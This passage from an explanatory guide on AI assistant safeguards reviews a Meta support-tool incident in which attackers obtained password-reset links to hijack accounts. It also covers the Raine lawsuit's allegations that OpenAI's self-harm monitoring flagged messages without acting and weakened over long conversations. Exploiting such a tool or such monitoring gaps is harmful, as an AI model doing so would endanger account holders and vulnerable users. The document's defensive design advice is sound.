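Meta says the fault lay outside the conversation. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, it writes that the support tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code. Because of the bug, the system never checked whether the email address a person gave matched the one on the account, so it sent password-reset links to strangers. Meta has an interest in blaming a bug rather than its assistant, but on either account a working check would have stopped the takeovers.

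The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by a breach dated April 17 and discovered on May 31. For more than six weeks, no alert led Meta to the problem. The number of people affected may be too high, because Meta's Nebraska letter describes its figure for that state as an upper limit that could include owners who had reset their own passwords.

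Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users authenticate again. It also promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool. The Next Web reported later claims that the method still worked. These conflict with Meta's statement, but some users may have been late to notice takeovers that happened before the tool was disabled.

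The attackers could not log in to accounts with two-factor authentication, even with a new password, because that login step did not depend on anything the assistant had done. An operator's own checks should be just as independent of the assistant. The shop's refund tool could take an order number, look up the purchase date in the order system and reject anything outside the return period, whatever the assistant had concluded. Monday's promise and the saved note would then make no difference on Tuesday. For real exceptions, the tool could require approval from a staff member whose account the assistant can't use.

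A check like this needs a rule that a program can apply. It can enforce a return period or a registered address, but it can't decide whether a bereaved customer deserves some flexibility. It also does nothing about harm caused by text alone, the kind alleged in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

### What the Raine complaint alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging in part that its monitoring system detected a crisis and did nothing effective about it.

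Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but that the systems never stopped a conversation. It also alleges that OpenAI's filter gave the last image Adam uploaded a self-harm score of 0%, despite everything he had discussed before.

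No court has tested these allegations. If the figures are right, they show the weakness of judging each message separately. A rule that acted only on scores above 90% would have been triggered 23 times in the whole period, whereas a weekly count would have shown the rise.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described significant risk factors dating from years before he used it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also argues he misused the product and broke its terms. The family's lawyer called that response "disturbing". The chat logs that OpenAI submitted are sealed, so outsiders can't check what either side selected from them.

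The two accounts are compatible in one respect, since ChatGPT could have recommended help more than 100 times while no system took a further step. Any operator that relies on a standard message needs a rule for what to do when a user has already received it many times and the warning signs are getting worse.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which it acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. This was a general statement about ChatGPT and conceded nothing about Adam's conversations. Raine and Raine also cite OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions with single prompts and 73.5% with multi-turn conversations. The two tests may have used different prompts, so the extra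 turns may not account for the whole drop.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025, and parents with linked accounts may receive a notice if the system and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It had earlier claimed more than 95% reliability in longer conversations, according to The Decoder. All of these figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and none measures what happened to real users.

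The lawsuits continue. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among the ChatGPT cases in a petition for joint handling. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lawyers, which does not settle what caused any death. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that another family sued in October over their son's suicide in April 2026. They allege that ChatGPT failed to alert them in the 23 days after he asked it about ending his life. That claim is also untested, but it concerns a period after OpenAI had introduced parental notices.

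### Responding to an attacker and to a person in distress

The same emotional message can come from someone trying to manipulate the assistant or from someone in danger, and a response that suits one can harm the other. The shop can respond to an attacker by withdrawing tools, giving little detail about what triggered the alert, and ending the conversation if the attacker persists. A person in distress treated this way loses a source of help and may conclude that speaking openly was a mistake.

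OpenAI treats threats to others differently from risk of self-harm. If a user plans violence against others, OpenAI may review the case, ban the user and report them to the police. If a user is at risk of self-harm, ChatGPT is meant to refuse to give dangerous details, calm the situation and direct the person to a crisis line or someone they trust. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In April 2026, it announced that adults would soon be able to name a contact who would be notified if the user might need support.

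The Raine dispute is partly about whether an assistant should end a conversation with someone in distress. Raine and Raine object that OpenAI had told ChatGPT never to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed suicide, and argue that a reasonable system would have ended the discussion, suggested help and alerted the authorities. OpenAI's current approach is to keep the user talking while refusing the harmful part of a request. The evidence so far doesn't show which approach is safer, but an assistant can refuse to give dangerous details and still keep talking with the person.

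The shop needs two separate queues for its alerts. Fraud staff can judge a disputed refund, but a customer who writes that he can't go on needs a quick response from someone trained to handle a crisis. If he is also asking for a refund that the rules forbid, the assistant can refuse it but still give him a crisis line number and pass the conversation to a person, without marking his account as suspicious because of his distress.
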